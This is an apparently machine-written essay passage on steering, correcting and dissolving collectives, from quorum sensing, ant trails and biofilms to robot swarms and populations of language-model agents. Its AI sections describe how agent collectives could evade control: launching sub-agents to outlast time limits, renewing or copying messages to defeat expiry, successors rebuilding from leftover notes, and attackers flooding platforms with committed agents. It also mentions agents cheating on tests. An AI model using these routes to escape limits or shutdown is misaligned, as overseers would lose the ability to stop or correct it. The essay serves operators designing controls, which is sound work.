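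Quenching works better as prevention than as a cure because, in many species, cells that detect a quorum release more signal, creating positive feedback. Suppose the cells in the example release ten times as much once switched on. At 100 cells per millilitre, the signal then settles at 10,000 units, and the rate of loss would have to rise more than tenfold to bring it back below the threshold. The treatment also has to continue, since the cells are still alive and will resume if the signal returns, so it counts as a pause in the terms used here.

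For AI agents, the nearest equivalent would be to hide messages showing that others have joined a project. Agents that join only because others have might then stay out, but an agent with its own reason to join would continue. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) treats the operator of a group of agents as someone who can steer it by choosing who sees what. Sharing information speeds up good outcomes when the choice that attracts each agent is also good for the group, and spreads harm when it isn't. An operator who cuts communication without knowing which case applies may make things worse.

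### Steering from within

Outsiders can also change a group by joining it. *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2005) describes simulated groups in which every animal kept its distance from very close neighbours and otherwise moved towards and aligned with the others. A few informed animals also had a preferred direction. The animals could not tell which of them were informed, yet the informed ones could guide the whole group, and larger groups needed a smaller share of them. The informed animals had to balance their preferred direction against staying with their neighbours. If they gave that direction too much weight, the group was more likely to split.

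A quorum gives a group some protection against being led astray. In *Quorum decision-making facilitates information transfer in fish shoals* (2008), Ward, Sumpter and colleagues towed model sticklebacks through a forked tank and watched whether live ones followed. A single fish tended to follow one model, but groups of four or eight largely ignored one and needed two before they followed. Their responses fitted a quorum formula with k of about 3.2, in which the threshold depended on how many fish were undecided or had gone the other way.

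The researchers then placed a model predator on one side. A fish on its own swam past it in one of 20 trials, an error rate of 5%. If two fish choose independently, the chance that both make this mistake is 0.25%, so a fish that waits for two leaders avoids copying most individual mistakes. But when the researchers sent two or more model fish past the predator, between 30% and 40% of the fish in groups of four or eight went the wrong way too. A quorum therefore protects much better against independent mistakes than against a few members working together.

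Robots have done the same to cockroaches. Cockroaches prefer dark shelters. Golman, Hagmann and Miller note that they are also more likely to stay in a shelter when others are nearby, which leads a group to gather in one place. In *Social integration of robots into groups of cockroaches to control self-organized choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) built small wheeled robots, coated them with cockroach scent and gave them a preference for the lighter of two shelters. Groups of cockroaches alone chose the lighter shelter in 27% of trials, while groups of 12 cockroaches and four robots chose it in 61%.

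These robots responded to company much as the cockroaches did, and in the remaining trials they often ended up in the dark shelter themselves. They were therefore not a committed minority, meaning members that keep to one behaviour whatever the others do. Their influence also depended on the scent, because the cockroaches would not have treated them as company without it. The robots changed only where the group rested, since it went into a shelter in either case.

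### Tipping points in people and language models

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether committed minorities could change a convention in groups of 20 to 30 people. Participants met online in changing pairs and tried to give the same name to a pictured face, earning money when they matched. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who had been told to always use the same alternative. Minorities below about 25% of the group failed to change the name, and larger ones succeeded.

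The tipping point can differ from 25%. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, note that tipping points in theoretical models range from 10% to 40%, and that some accounts of real social change involve minorities as small as 0.3%. They then ran a similar game with language models.

In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last few interactions, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a population. With 24 agents and ten possible names, groups running nearly all the models agreed on a name within 15 rounds, where a round is enough interactions for the whole population to take part. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. Early in games with two possible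 names, agents running Llama 3.1 kept their name 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure.

Some names were stronger than others, meaning that populations starting from nothing settled on them more often, even when individual agents showed no initial preference. To measure how firmly a population held a name, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful uses of it, then introduced committed agents that always used the alternative.

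| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn the stronger name | Committed agents needed to overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name on their own, while populations of Llama 2 gave up the stronger one only when the group pushing for the change made up two-thirds of the population. Each figure comes from three to ten runs, and for most models a change counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might succeed with more time. The models are also old. Still, the thresholds vary so much that one model's threshold is a poor guide to another's.

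Small trials can also mislead because a test with 20 agents might show a mixture of outcomes where a much larger deployed population would have only one. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how often models choose each name for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate much larger populations. As populations grew, chance mattered less, until every run that reached agreement ended with the same name. For one model and pair of names, this took about 10,000 agents.

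### When the change lasts

Someone correcting a group would like the change to survive after the committed agents leave. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this in a setting with no points and no memory. They showed an agent a list of all the other agents' opinions on a question with two answers, asked which it supported, and repeated this with randomly chosen agents. Across nine models and 100 questions, the probability of choosing the first answer fitted the curve

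P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where m runs from −1, when everyone supports the second answer, to +1, when everyone supports the first. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, much as k does in the quorum formula, and h measures their own leaning towards the first answer. A group can stay in agreement against its leaning only if β is above 1 and h is small enough. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27 in either direction.

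De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to a group of 50 ordinary ones running Google's Gemma 3. The group changed its opinion on gender self-identification versus classification by biological sex, and kept the new opinion after the 35 were removed. But on renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents produced only a temporary change. With Gemma 3, a lasting change against the agents' own leaning was possible on more than 60% of the questions, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

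In the equations, the number of committed agents needed to overturn a group's agreement on one answer also depends on the agents' leaning. With β = 2 and no leaning, it takes about 19 committed agents for every 100 ordinary ones. That number falls to 11 if the agents lean slightly towards the new answer (by 0.1), and rises to 28 if they lean slightly against it.

In practice, agents rarely hear from everyone. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the naming game with 10,000 agents on networks where some had many more contacts than others. On the most uneven network, the median minority of agents committed to an alternative needed to overturn a name was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were scattered at random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. On a more even network, the figures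 were 6%, 13% and 15%. Some names collapsed without any committed agents, while others survived until every agent was committed to the alternative.

The number of committed agents needed also depends on which alternative they promote. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that in populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could move everyone from one name to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some direct changes were impossible with any number of committed agents. Moving the population to a third name first sometimes made these changes possible, or reduced the number of committed agents required, though fewer than one in ten such detours lowered the total needed over both steps. When three names were available, committed agents could often withdraw before the change was complete, but in 3% to 13% of cases leaving too early let the third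 name win.

### Correcting an AI network with committed agents

These results suggest that a group of AI agents that nobody can command could be corrected by adding agents that hold to the desired behaviour until the rest follow. By the medians for the most uneven network, correcting the 1,200 or so OpenAI agents that METR investigated would take 36 committed agents in the best-connected positions, about 190 placed at random or 420 at the edges. These figures show the value of good positions but do not predict what would have happened, because choosing a name is much simpler than abandoning a project.

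In the naming game, an agent benefits from a name only when it matches its partner's. An agent that has found a way to cheat on a test may benefit from cheating whatever the others do, in which case a change in the majority removes only part of its motive. Committed agents are most likely to succeed in changing habits that agents keep mainly because others do, such as a message format, a division of labour or a shared belief about which project matters.

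Stopping is also harder to promote than an alternative activity. A committed agent in these experiments influences others by taking part in every interaction. An agent that goes idle sends no messages, and the others soon stop noticing it. To spread a stop, committed agents would have to keep announcing that the project is over, decline tasks and give every newcomer the same answer. Even then, the most plausible result is a correction, with the agents still running and in contact.

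The agents also have to hear the newcomers and give weight to what they do. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* found that agents free to choose their own contacts formed like-minded clusters, whereas one side's opinions dominated when the network was random or fixed. Committed agents might therefore convert those willing to listen and lose touch with the rest. Some models may give peers little authority. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), which gave agents impossible tasks under strict rules, a model called Fable did not treat other agents' rule-breaking as permission to do the same. It usually reported the problem and stopped. That is reassuring if the peers are misbehaving, but it also suggests that well-behaved peers may have limited influence on a model that has misread its instructions.

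An attacker could do all of this too. Passaro and colleagues point out that committed agents only have to be persistent and well connected, and don't need to break into anything or alter other agents. One person may be able to register hundreds of agents on an open platform, and De Marzo and colleagues note that a small group can look larger by posting more than its share. The ordinary agents in these experiments had no way to tell a committed agent from a peer that happened to disagree, or a helpful committed agent from a hostile one.

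Operators can make this kind of attack harder by limiting how many agents one person may add, checking who runs them, and monitoring the best-connected agents. Voting rules that still work when some members are dishonest help protect formal decisions. But making agents less responsive to their peers protects a harmful consensus as well as a good one, so operators would lose some of their ability to correct the group.

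The side promoting what the agents already lean towards needs fewer committed agents. In the example with β = 2, a defender on that side needs 11 per 100, while an attacker pushing the other way needs 28. Training agents to lean towards safe behaviour would therefore make harmful agreements easier to undo and good ones harder to overturn. Developers would have to measure that leaning in groups, though, because Ashery and colleagues found strong collective preferences among agents that showed none when tested alone.

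## How collectives dissolve, and traces that outlast their members

Dissolving a collective goes further than correcting it, because dissolution ends the members' ties and shared memory. Living collectives can dissolve in at least four ways: their signals fade, or their members follow a programme for leaving, die without replacement, or kill themselves on cue. How easily a collective can start again depends on what it leaves behind.

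### A trail that needs renewing

The attractive scent on a Pharaoh's ant trail soon fades, so the trail lasts only while ants keep renewing it. Jeanson, Ratnieks and Deneubourg, in *Pheromone trail decay rates on different substrates in the Pharaoh's ant*, measured how quickly it fades. They let ants feed at the end of one branch of a forked path until the branch had carried about 60 ants a minute for 20 minutes. They then stopped the ants from adding scent and counted how many later ants took each branch. On plastic, 80% chose the marked branch at first, and the preference disappeared within 25 minutes. On newspaper, 70% chose it at first, and the preference disappeared within 8 minutes. The scent's estimated half-life was about nine minutes on plastic and three minutes on newspaper.

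A worked example shows how much traffic such a trail needs. Suppose each visitor adds one unit of scent, the half-life is ten minutes, and ants notice a trail only if it holds at least 5 units. Scent with this half-life disappears at an hourly rate of 6 × ln 2, or about 4.16 times the amount present. With n visitors an hour, the trail settles where gains equal losses, at a strength of

S = n / 4.16

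Sixty ants an hour keep the trail at a strength of about 14 units, and 21 an hour keep it at about 5. Below 21 an hour, the trail becomes too weak for ants to notice, so fewer come and it vanishes.

Heavy traffic does little to prolong the trail after visits stop. With 60 visitors an hour, the trail stays noticeable for another 15 minutes. With 600 an hour, it starts ten times stronger but lasts only 49 minutes, because the scent still halves every ten minutes. The half-life matters much more. If it were a day, three or four visitors a day would be enough to maintain the trail.

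Pharaoh's ants also have a long-lasting scent, which Robinson and colleagues describe as a "memory" that marks the whole trail network, while the short-lived scents show where ants are foraging now. Jackson, Martin and colleagues (2006), in *Longevity and detection of persistent foraging trails in Pharaoh's ants Monomorium Pharaonis*, found that colonies could reopen a disused trail after 24 hours if 1,000 to 2,000 ant passages had formed it, and after 48 hours if 4,000 to 8,000 had. Only 27.5% of foragers were highly successful at detecting a day-old trail, but 57% improved after five hours alone without food. A minority of hungry ants could bring back a trail that an observer judging by traffic would have thought gone.

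### Memory outside the members

A trace is a mark left in a shared environment that later guides other members. Biologists call coordination through traces stigmergy. Theraulaz and Bonabeau, in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, explain that Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the idea in 1959 to resolve the paradox that social insects work as if they were alone, yet their activities appear coordinated.

According to *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, the chance that a worker building a nest picks up or drops a pellet of material depends on what it meets at that spot, such as the shape of a growing pillar. Researchers still disagree about the exact cue, but responding to it lets each worker continue what others began. *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* describes insects' scent marks as a collective memory for animals that cannot remember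 their own actions.

Killing the members of such a group does not erase this memory. If every termite working on a pillar died, the half-built pillar would still stand, and it would stimulate any workers that found it later to add to it. Destroying the pillar but leaving the termites would not be enough either, because they could start another.

### A circle with no exit

Fading traces don't help if the members keep renewing them for no purpose. Army ants follow the ants ahead of them and the scent those ants leave. A group that loses contact with the main column can end up running in a dense circle, called a mill, until all its members die of exhaustion, according to a scientific account quoted in the New Statesman. Researchers have reproduced mills in the laboratory. Each ant follows a rule that normally works, and its scent helps keep the others on the track, but no rule makes an ant leave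 when it passes the same place again.

Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) quotes the naturalist William Beebe's description of an ant mill 365 metres around in British Guiana. The column was six lines wide in many places, and most of the ants carried eggs or larvae, as they would when moving to a new home. The column almost disappeared during an hour of heavy rain, but the lines rejoined when the sun came out and the mill continued.

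Beebe's ants apparently escaped their circle, although Futility Closet says ants cannot break out of one. According to the blog post *Ant Death Spiral*, each lap took two and a half hours and the mill lasted two days, with more and more dead ants along the route. Then a few workers strayed from the trail, and the raid marched off into the forest. The ants escaped because some of them followed the trail imperfectly. AI agents in an endless dialogue loop have a similar problem if every agent always replies.

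### Bacteria with a programme for leaving

A scent trail dissolves when ants merely stop maintaining it. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, has to do more. Its cells live on surfaces in biofilms, communities held together by a matrix of sugars, proteins and DNA that the cells produce. Killing bacteria in a biofilm can take up to 1,000 times as much antibiotic as killing free-swimming ones. Kalia, Resch and colleagues (2022), in *The Alginate and Motility Regulator AmrZ is Essential for the Regulation*, and Wille and Coenye (2020), in *Biofilm dispersion*, describe how the cells get out:

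1. Conditions change, for example when oxygen runs short, the food supply shifts or nitric oxide builds up.
2. Sensor proteins detect the change and activate enzymes that break down c-di-GMP, a messenger molecule inside the cell. High levels of it keep a cell settled, and low levels favour swimming.
3. As c-di-GMP falls, the cell produces enzymes that cut the matrix and switches on genes for movement.
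4. Between 10 and 20 minutes after the trigger, cells leave the biofilm.

Barraud, Hassett and colleagues (2006), in *Involvement of Nitric Oxide in Biofilm Dispersal of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, tested how nitric oxide affects biofilm dispersal. Biofilms of a mutant that could not make the gas through its metabolism had not dispersed after six days, while those of a mutant that could not break it down dispersed more than usual. The researchers then treated day-old biofilms with a chemical that releases nitric oxide, at a dose too low to kill the cells. A day later, the biofilm covered 80% less of the glass and more bacteria were swimming in the liquid. Antimicrobials that had done little to untreated biofilms removed nearly all of what was left.

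Nitric oxide seems to start the cells' own dispersal programme early. In *Nitric Oxide Donor Spermine-NONOate Elicits Endogenous Dispersal-Associated Transcriptional Responses*, Bertran Forga, Fairfull-Smith and colleagues (2026) found that a source of the gas increased the activity of nine of the 14 genes that mark spontaneous dispersal. But each cell needs working genes to carry out the programme. When Kalia and colleagues disabled a regulator gene called *amrZ*, the bacteria formed normal biofilms but did not disperse, even when the researchers made them produce matrix-cutting enzymes.

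The dose matters too. The chemical that Barraud and colleagues used made biofilms grow to four times the normal size when its concentration was 150,000 times higher. Wille and Coenye report that too little nitric oxide can lead the bacteria to make a protein that removes the gas, so that a stronger dose later fails to disperse them. An incomplete attempt to dissolve a collective can therefore make the next attempt harder.

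Even successful dispersal leaves living bacteria behind. In a mouse experiment that Wille and Coenye describe, enzymes that broke up biofilms in infected wounds released bacteria into the blood within five hours and caused fatal blood poisoning. An antibiotic given at the same time prevented this. In a trial with cystic fibrosis patients, clusters of bacteria shrank while the patients received nitric oxide and antibiotics, but grew back to the size seen in the placebo group after treatment ended. The released cells may be well suited to forming new biofilms. *Distinct transcriptome and traits of freshly dispersed Pseudomonas aeruginosa cells* (Kalia and Sauer, 2024) cites earlier work in which dispersed cells attached to surfaces more readily than ordinary free-swimming bacteria.

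Breaking up a group of AI agents by closing their shared channel carries a similar risk. The agents keep running, and each can take what it has learned to another group. An operator would need a way to deal with the scattered agents when closing the channel, just as doctors would combine dispersal with an antibiotic.

### Colonies that end with the season

A bumblebee colony in a temperate climate usually lasts for one season. A queen that mated the previous year survives the winter alone, founds a nest in spring and raises workers. Each worker lives only a few weeks, but the colony grows as long as new workers emerge faster than old ones die. Later in the season, the colony switches to raising males and new queens, so the workforce shrinks. By winter, the old queen, her workers and the males are dead. The new queens that have mated survive, and each can found a colony in spring.

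A bumblebee colony ends because it stops replacing its workers, not just because they have short lives. Honeybee workers also live for only a few weeks in summer, but their colony can last for years because it keeps raising replacements, including new queens. The colonies that succeed a bumblebee colony start with the old queen's genes, but without her workers or the food stored in her nest.

### Death on cue

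In apoptosis, a cell in an animal's body takes itself apart. Severe internal damage or a death signal from another cell can trigger it. Many cells also begin apoptosis if they stop receiving survival signals from their surroundings. Enzymes called caspases then activate one another and cut up the proteins that maintain the cell's structure. The cell shrinks and breaks into sealed fragments. Markers on the fragments' surfaces attract other cells, which consume the fragments before their contents can leak out and damage the tissue.

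In a human embryo, apoptosis, or programmed cell death, removes the tissue between the developing fingers. It clears away both the cells and their remains, so it leaves less to revive than an abandoned termite nest does. A cell that depends on survival signals dies when those signals stop, even if no signal tells it to die. Computer engineers use the same principle in a lease, a permission to run that expires unless someone renews it.

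Olsen and Siegelmann (2007), in *A Multi-Agent System that Attains Longevity via Death*, built deliberate death into a simulation called HADES. Its agents are simple programs on a three-dimensional grid and use no AI model. Healthy agents, which number up to 4,000, keep empty space around themselves and copy themselves when there is room. Accumulated damage occasionally produces an irregular agent, which copies itself even when there is no room and pushes healthy agents aside. If nothing stops them, irregular agents can fill the grid with 32,000 copies.

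No agent in HADES can kill another directly. When an agent intrudes on a healthy agent's space, the healthy agent sends a short-range "Please Die" signal. An agent that receives enough signals dies, sending an "I Died" signal with twice the range. Irregular agents sit close together, so one death can set off others in the cluster, but most healthy agents are too far apart for this to happen. Honeybees' stop signals, by contrast, did not set off further signals after hornet attacks.

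Olsen and Siegelmann ran each version for 1,000 steps:

| When agents die | Healthy agents at the end | Irregular agents at the end |
|---|---|---|
| After any two signals | 2,996 | 89 |
| After two signals of the same kind | 2,588 | 105 |
| After ten signals of the same kind | 18 | 720 |
| After two of the same kind, with signalling delayed until there are 1,000 irregular agents | 2,021 | 224 |
| After two of the same kind, with signalling delayed until there are 10,000 irregular agents | 15 | 656 |

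Without the "I Died" signal, the number of irregular agents reached about 30,000. An early response and a low threshold both helped a great deal, but no version removed every irregular agent, and a single survivor can restart the growth.

The results also assume that an irregular agent, which has lost all four of the rules that regulate its behaviour, still dies when it receives enough "Please Die" signals. An AI agent that has stopped following instructions might ignore them. HADES also prevents irregular agents from sending these signals. If hostile agents could send them, the low threshold that works best here would let two false messages kill a healthy agent.

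HADES is designed to preserve the collective, and the simulation shows how a group can outlive nearly all its members. Apart from any signals, each healthy agent has a 0.24% chance of dying at each step. At that rate, only about 9% of the starting agents would survive 1,000 steps, but healthy agents with room to copy themselves do so slightly more often than they die. If copying stopped, the population would halve about every 290 steps, and 4,000 agents would dwindle to one after about 3,500 steps.

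### Limits on AI agents and their messages

Developers limit AI agents' lifetimes by capping their steps, running time or spending. Strands Agents' *Multi-agent patterns*, a lesson on a toolkit for building agents, applies such limits to a "swarm" whose members hand a task to one another without an orchestrator. It warns that nothing in this structure prevents the agents from passing the task back and forth. Its example allows ten handoffs and ten agent turns in total, with two minutes for each turn and five minutes for the whole swarm. The software also checks the last six handoffs and stops the swarm if the task is looping among the same few agents.

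Most of these caps apply to the whole swarm, which is possible because one program runs all the agents and counts their handoffs. Independent agents have no common counter. If 100 of them are limited to 50 steps each, their total is limited to 5,000 steps only as long as nobody launches another agent.

A project can also outlast an agent's time limit if the agent launches a sub-agent to continue it. For example, an agent with a one-hour limit might launch another after 59 minutes. If each new agent gets a full hour and does the same, the chain can continue indefinitely. Limiting each new agent to its parent's remaining time prevents this, because the whole chain must then stop by the original deadline. The launcher has to enforce this rule, and the rule doesn't stop unrelated agents from taking over the work.

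Messages can have limited lifetimes too, but they don't fade as a scent does. A message stays fully readable until it expires, and a single agent can renew it or copy it. Suppose a message disappears ten minutes after its last renewal, and every agent that visits the board renews it. If visits come at random, the average time before the message disappears rises steeply with traffic:

| Visits per hour | Average life of the message |
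|---|---|
| 6 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 5 hours |
| 60 | 15 days |

An expiry rule that works on a quiet board may therefore do almost nothing on a busy one. Operators could count the ten minutes from the first posting and forbid renewals, but an agent could still copy the text into a new message.

### When successors inherit the work

Suppose each agent is limited to 20 minutes and a new one starts every half hour. No two agents run at the same time, so they cannot talk to each other. The project can still continue for months, with every agent obeying its limit, if each leaves notes in a file that lasts for a day. But if the notes disappear within ten minutes of an agent's last edit, the next agent has to start without them.

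Whether limited lives end a collective therefore depends on the supply of new agents and on what those agents find:

| | Traces disappear | Traces remain |
|---|---|---|
| **No new agents start** | The collective dissolves | The activity stops, but an agent launched later could revive it |
| **New agents keep starting** | Newcomers have to rebuild the collective from nothing | Successors can carry on the work |

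Limiting each agent's lifespan works best when the group's knowledge exists only in the running agents and no new agents replace them. Deleting the group's notes while new agents keep arriving is less dependable, because newcomers that run the same model and face the same task may rebuild what their predecessors had. The OpenAI agents did this after losing a message board, much as young bumblebee queens start new colonies without the old nest.

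Finding every trace is also difficult, because agents can leave traces unintentionally. A half-finished program with a list of failing tests may prompt a new agent to continue the work even without instructions, as a half-built pillar does for a termite. An operator who relies on agents' limited lifetimes to end a collective therefore also needs to control whatever launches new agents.

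## Stopping and steering robot swarms

Engineers who build a robot swarm write the rules that each robot follows, so they can build in a way to stop the swarm. Laboratory swarms usually have one, and it is usually triggered from outside the swarm.

### A switch above the table

*Kilobot* (Rubenstein, Ahler and colleagues, 2013) describes a robot designed for experiments with hundreds or thousands of robots at once. Each Kilobot is 3.3 centimetres across, contains $14 worth of parts, and moves on stiff legs by vibrating. It exchanges infrared messages with neighbours up to about 10 centimetres away. In one demonstration, 100 Kilobots that had been blinking at random came to blink together within 80 seconds. They did this with no robot leading, as each adjusted its own clock to its neighbours' signals.

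An infrared transmitter above the table sends messages to every robot at once. The operator can use it to load a new program, or to start, pause, stop or restart the current one. Rubenstein and colleagues built it for convenience, because if finding and flipping a switch took three seconds per robot, turning on 1,000 robots would take 50 minutes. A sleep message shuts down the whole swarm in a few seconds. Each sleeping robot then wakes once a minute, listens for 10 milliseconds, and goes back to sleep unless it receives a wake-up message.

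Kilobots behave in a decentralized way but have a central off switch. The switch works only if its transmitter covers the whole area, every robot has a working receiver, and each robot's program still acts on the transmitted message. A robot that has moved out of range, or whose program has crashed with the motors on, may keep moving.

### Passing the stop along

Where no transmitter covers the whole swarm, as may happen underground or underwater, the robots have to relay a stop command to one another. If a swarm is two metres across and messages travel 10 centimetres, the command needs at least 20 relays to cross it. If each relay works 99% of the time, a single chain of 20 succeeds only 82% of the time. Parallel chains make success much more likely, but a robot out of range of all the others receives nothing until another comes near. Robots must also pass the command on before they shut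 down, or they break the chain.

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), robots wandered over a tiled floor and pooled their measurements, communicating only within 10 centimetres. A run ended when a signal relayed from robot to robot had told every robot that the group's estimate had settled. This worked even with eight robots on 3.6 square metres, where most robots were out of contact most of the time. In simulations that kept the floor area per robot constant, going from 8 robots to 120 less than doubled the typical time to finish, although one robot alone in a corner could delay the end.

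Relaying also means that one faulty robot can halt the swarm if every robot obeys and repeats any stop message. Honeybees largely avoid this problem, because a dancer usually needs several stop signals before she stops, and bees that receive the signals do not seem to pass them on. Robots could likewise wait for messages from several neighbours, though the swarm would then stop more slowly. Or the operator could attach a digital signature to the stop message. This is a code that any robot can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, so robots could relay the operator's message but not create a valid one themselves.

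### Stopping when a signal disappears

A drone that cuts its motors will fall, so stopping a drone swarm safely requires a manoeuvre such as hovering, flying home or landing. Many autopilots can begin one automatically when the drone loses radio contact with its operator, so that the drone continues its mission only while it receives the operator's signal.

An operator can stop a swarm without reaching every drone if each drone is designed to land when it stops receiving a permission signal. The operator only has to stop sending the signal. A drone that flies out of range also lands, whereas it would miss a stop command and fly on. The permission has to come from outside the swarm, because drones that could renew it for one another might keep each other in the air.

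If drones land whenever they lose the signal, anyone who jams it can ground the swarm. Short interruptions would also cause needless landings unless each drone waits before reacting, but a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres during a ten-second wait. When many drones react together, they need separate heights or landing places, or they may collide on the way to the same spot.

Cutting the links between robots, for example by jamming, may do little to stop a swarm whose training has made it robust to poor communication. *EgoSwarm* (2026) trained a control program for groups of robots partly on demonstrations by groups of people. The robots succeeded in 72.2% of trials across three tasks, and their success rate fell by only 5.5 percentage points when messages from their neighbours were missing or late.

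### Robots that fail halfway

A swarm can also stop without a command when some of its robots fail. Bjerknes and Winfield tested how many failures this takes in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, using ten small wheeled robots that had to travel together to an infrared beacon.

Each robot in the experiment could sense only whether the beacon's light was reaching it or other robots were in the way, not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow did, so they tended to edge outwards, towards the beacon. Any robot that had not needed to avoid another for 2.5 seconds turned back towards the centre of the group, which kept the swarm together. Together, these behaviours made the swarm drift slowly towards the beacon, which required at least five robots.

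Bjerknes and Winfield considered three types of failure. A completely dead robot is just an obstacle. A robot with broken infrared sensors may wander off. A robot with broken motors stands still but goes on flashing the infrared signal that attracts its neighbours, so it works like an anchor. The researchers switched off one or two robots in different ways and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them:

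| Failure | Average time for the swarm to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if a failed robot caused no delay | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with broken motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with broken motors | 1,279 seconds, with the swarm reaching the beacon in only six of ten runs |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, while one with broken motors delayed it by more than nine. Healthy robots sometimes stayed behind with a robot that couldn't move. When two robots had broken motors, as many as three healthy ones stayed behind.

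To estimate how long a swarm will keep working, Bjerknes and Winfield first treated it as a system that needs any *k* of its *N* robots. If robots fail independently after an average of *M* hours, each is still working at time *t* with probability p = e^(−t/M). The chance that at least *k* still work is

P = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i), summed from i = k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*. With ten robots, a minimum of five and an average life of eight hours, the swarm has a 99.5% chance of still working after 100 minutes, 84% after four hours and 29% after eight.

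This formula, in which spare robots always help, leaves out the anchoring, so the researchers added the time a swarm needs to get clear of a failed robot. A swarm's width is proportional to √N and its speed is proportional to 1/√N, so the time it takes to move half its width is proportional to N. A swarm of ten robots took 879 seconds, which gives about 88 seconds for each robot in the swarm. Based on the runs with two broken robots, the researchers also assumed that a swarm breaks down once more than 10% of its robots have failed.

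Larger swarms are then less reliable. A swarm of 40 robots needs almost an hour to get clear of one failed robot. Between four and five more are expected to fail in that hour, but the swarm can tolerate only four. A swarm of 80 needs nearly two hours, during which about 17 are expected to fail, and it can tolerate only eight. In the model, reliability is about 90% for 20 robots but only 50% for 40. If the robots lasted 24 hours on average, a swarm could have 70 robots instead of 20 and still be 90% reliable.

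The exact figures are not very reliable, because the 10% limit comes from a single swarm size and the travel rule from a single design. The argument also does not cover robots that can each do the job alone. Still, it shows that size alone does not make a swarm harder to stop, contrary to a common assumption.

An operator who wants to remove one robot and let the others carry on should switch off its signals as well as its motors, since disabling only the motors may be worse than removing the robot entirely. To stop the whole swarm, an operator might instead leave the signals on so that the disabled robot anchors the others, though this failed to hold the swarm in most runs. A similar problem could arise with AI agents if an operator revoked an agent's permission to edit files but left it able to claim tasks, because other agents might wait for work that it could no longer do.

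Bjerknes and Winfield suggest that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which robots detect and isolate failed neighbours, though they expect partial failures to be hard to detect. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) notes that shutting down, isolating or abandoning faulty robots stops them from anchoring the swarm in place, but that a swarm that needs a minimum number of robots can still run short on a long task. It proposes predicting failures, since many come from gradual wear.

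### Changing course with fewer neighbours

In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) found that more communication made a swarm of 50 Kilobots harder to redirect. The robots had to agree on the best of several sites. Each robot remembered one site and sent messages for it, more often if the site was good. It read one message at a time, picked at random from those its neighbours had sent. If that message was for a different site, the robot dropped its own choice and took up one from a later message, a form of the cross-inhibition seen in honeybees.

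The robots started out agreeing on a site of quality 0.6, and then a site of quality 0.8 appeared. The swarm moved to the better site every time when messages travelled only a short distance, but not reliably when every robot could receive messages from every other.

To see why, suppose one robot has found the new site and 49 still favour the old one. If every robot receives every message, the new site accounts for 0.8 of every 0.8 + 48 × 0.6 messages available to any other robot, or 2.7%. A robot that drops the old site after reading one of these messages will almost certainly switch back after reading the next. But if a robot has only two neighbours in range, one favouring each site, the new site accounts for 57% of the messages. A small group favouring the new site can then form locally before meeting the majority.

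The communication range can be too short, because robots with a very short range rarely meet and the change takes longer. A long range is still the fastest way to spread plain information, so a stop command that every robot obeys on first receipt should travel as far as possible. A correction that robots don't automatically adopt may work better if it starts among a few neighbours.

This differs from the simulated naming games, in which committed agents did best in the most connected positions, because those agents never switched opinions. The robots that discovered the better site could be converted back by the majority, so contact with many others let them spread their opinion but also put them at risk of losing it.

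Stubborn robots can also stop a swarm from deciding at all. *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022) tested swarms of 100 robots, some of which never changed their choice. These stubborn robots were split evenly between two options. When the other robots simply copied a neighbour's choice, four stubborn ones were enough to keep the swarm undecided for most of the experiment. When they used cross-inhibition, the swarm quickly chose an option and kept to it despite 20 stubborn robots. With 30, it still formed large majorities but switched between the options more than once in an hour.

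If a swarm has to agree before it acts and its members decide by copying, a few robots pushing for opposing options could therefore stall it. Cross-inhibition makes the swarm harder to stall, and in simulations by Zakir and colleagues it also broke ties between equally good options, as in the honeybee models. But according to *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025), copying usually picks the better option more often than cross-inhibition when no robots ignore their peers, and cross-inhibition occasionally settles on the worse one.

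### Giving an order time to work

Human operators can also disrupt a swarm by correcting it too often. Researchers use the term *neglect benevolence* for cases in which a swarm does better if the operator leaves it alone for a while after giving an order.

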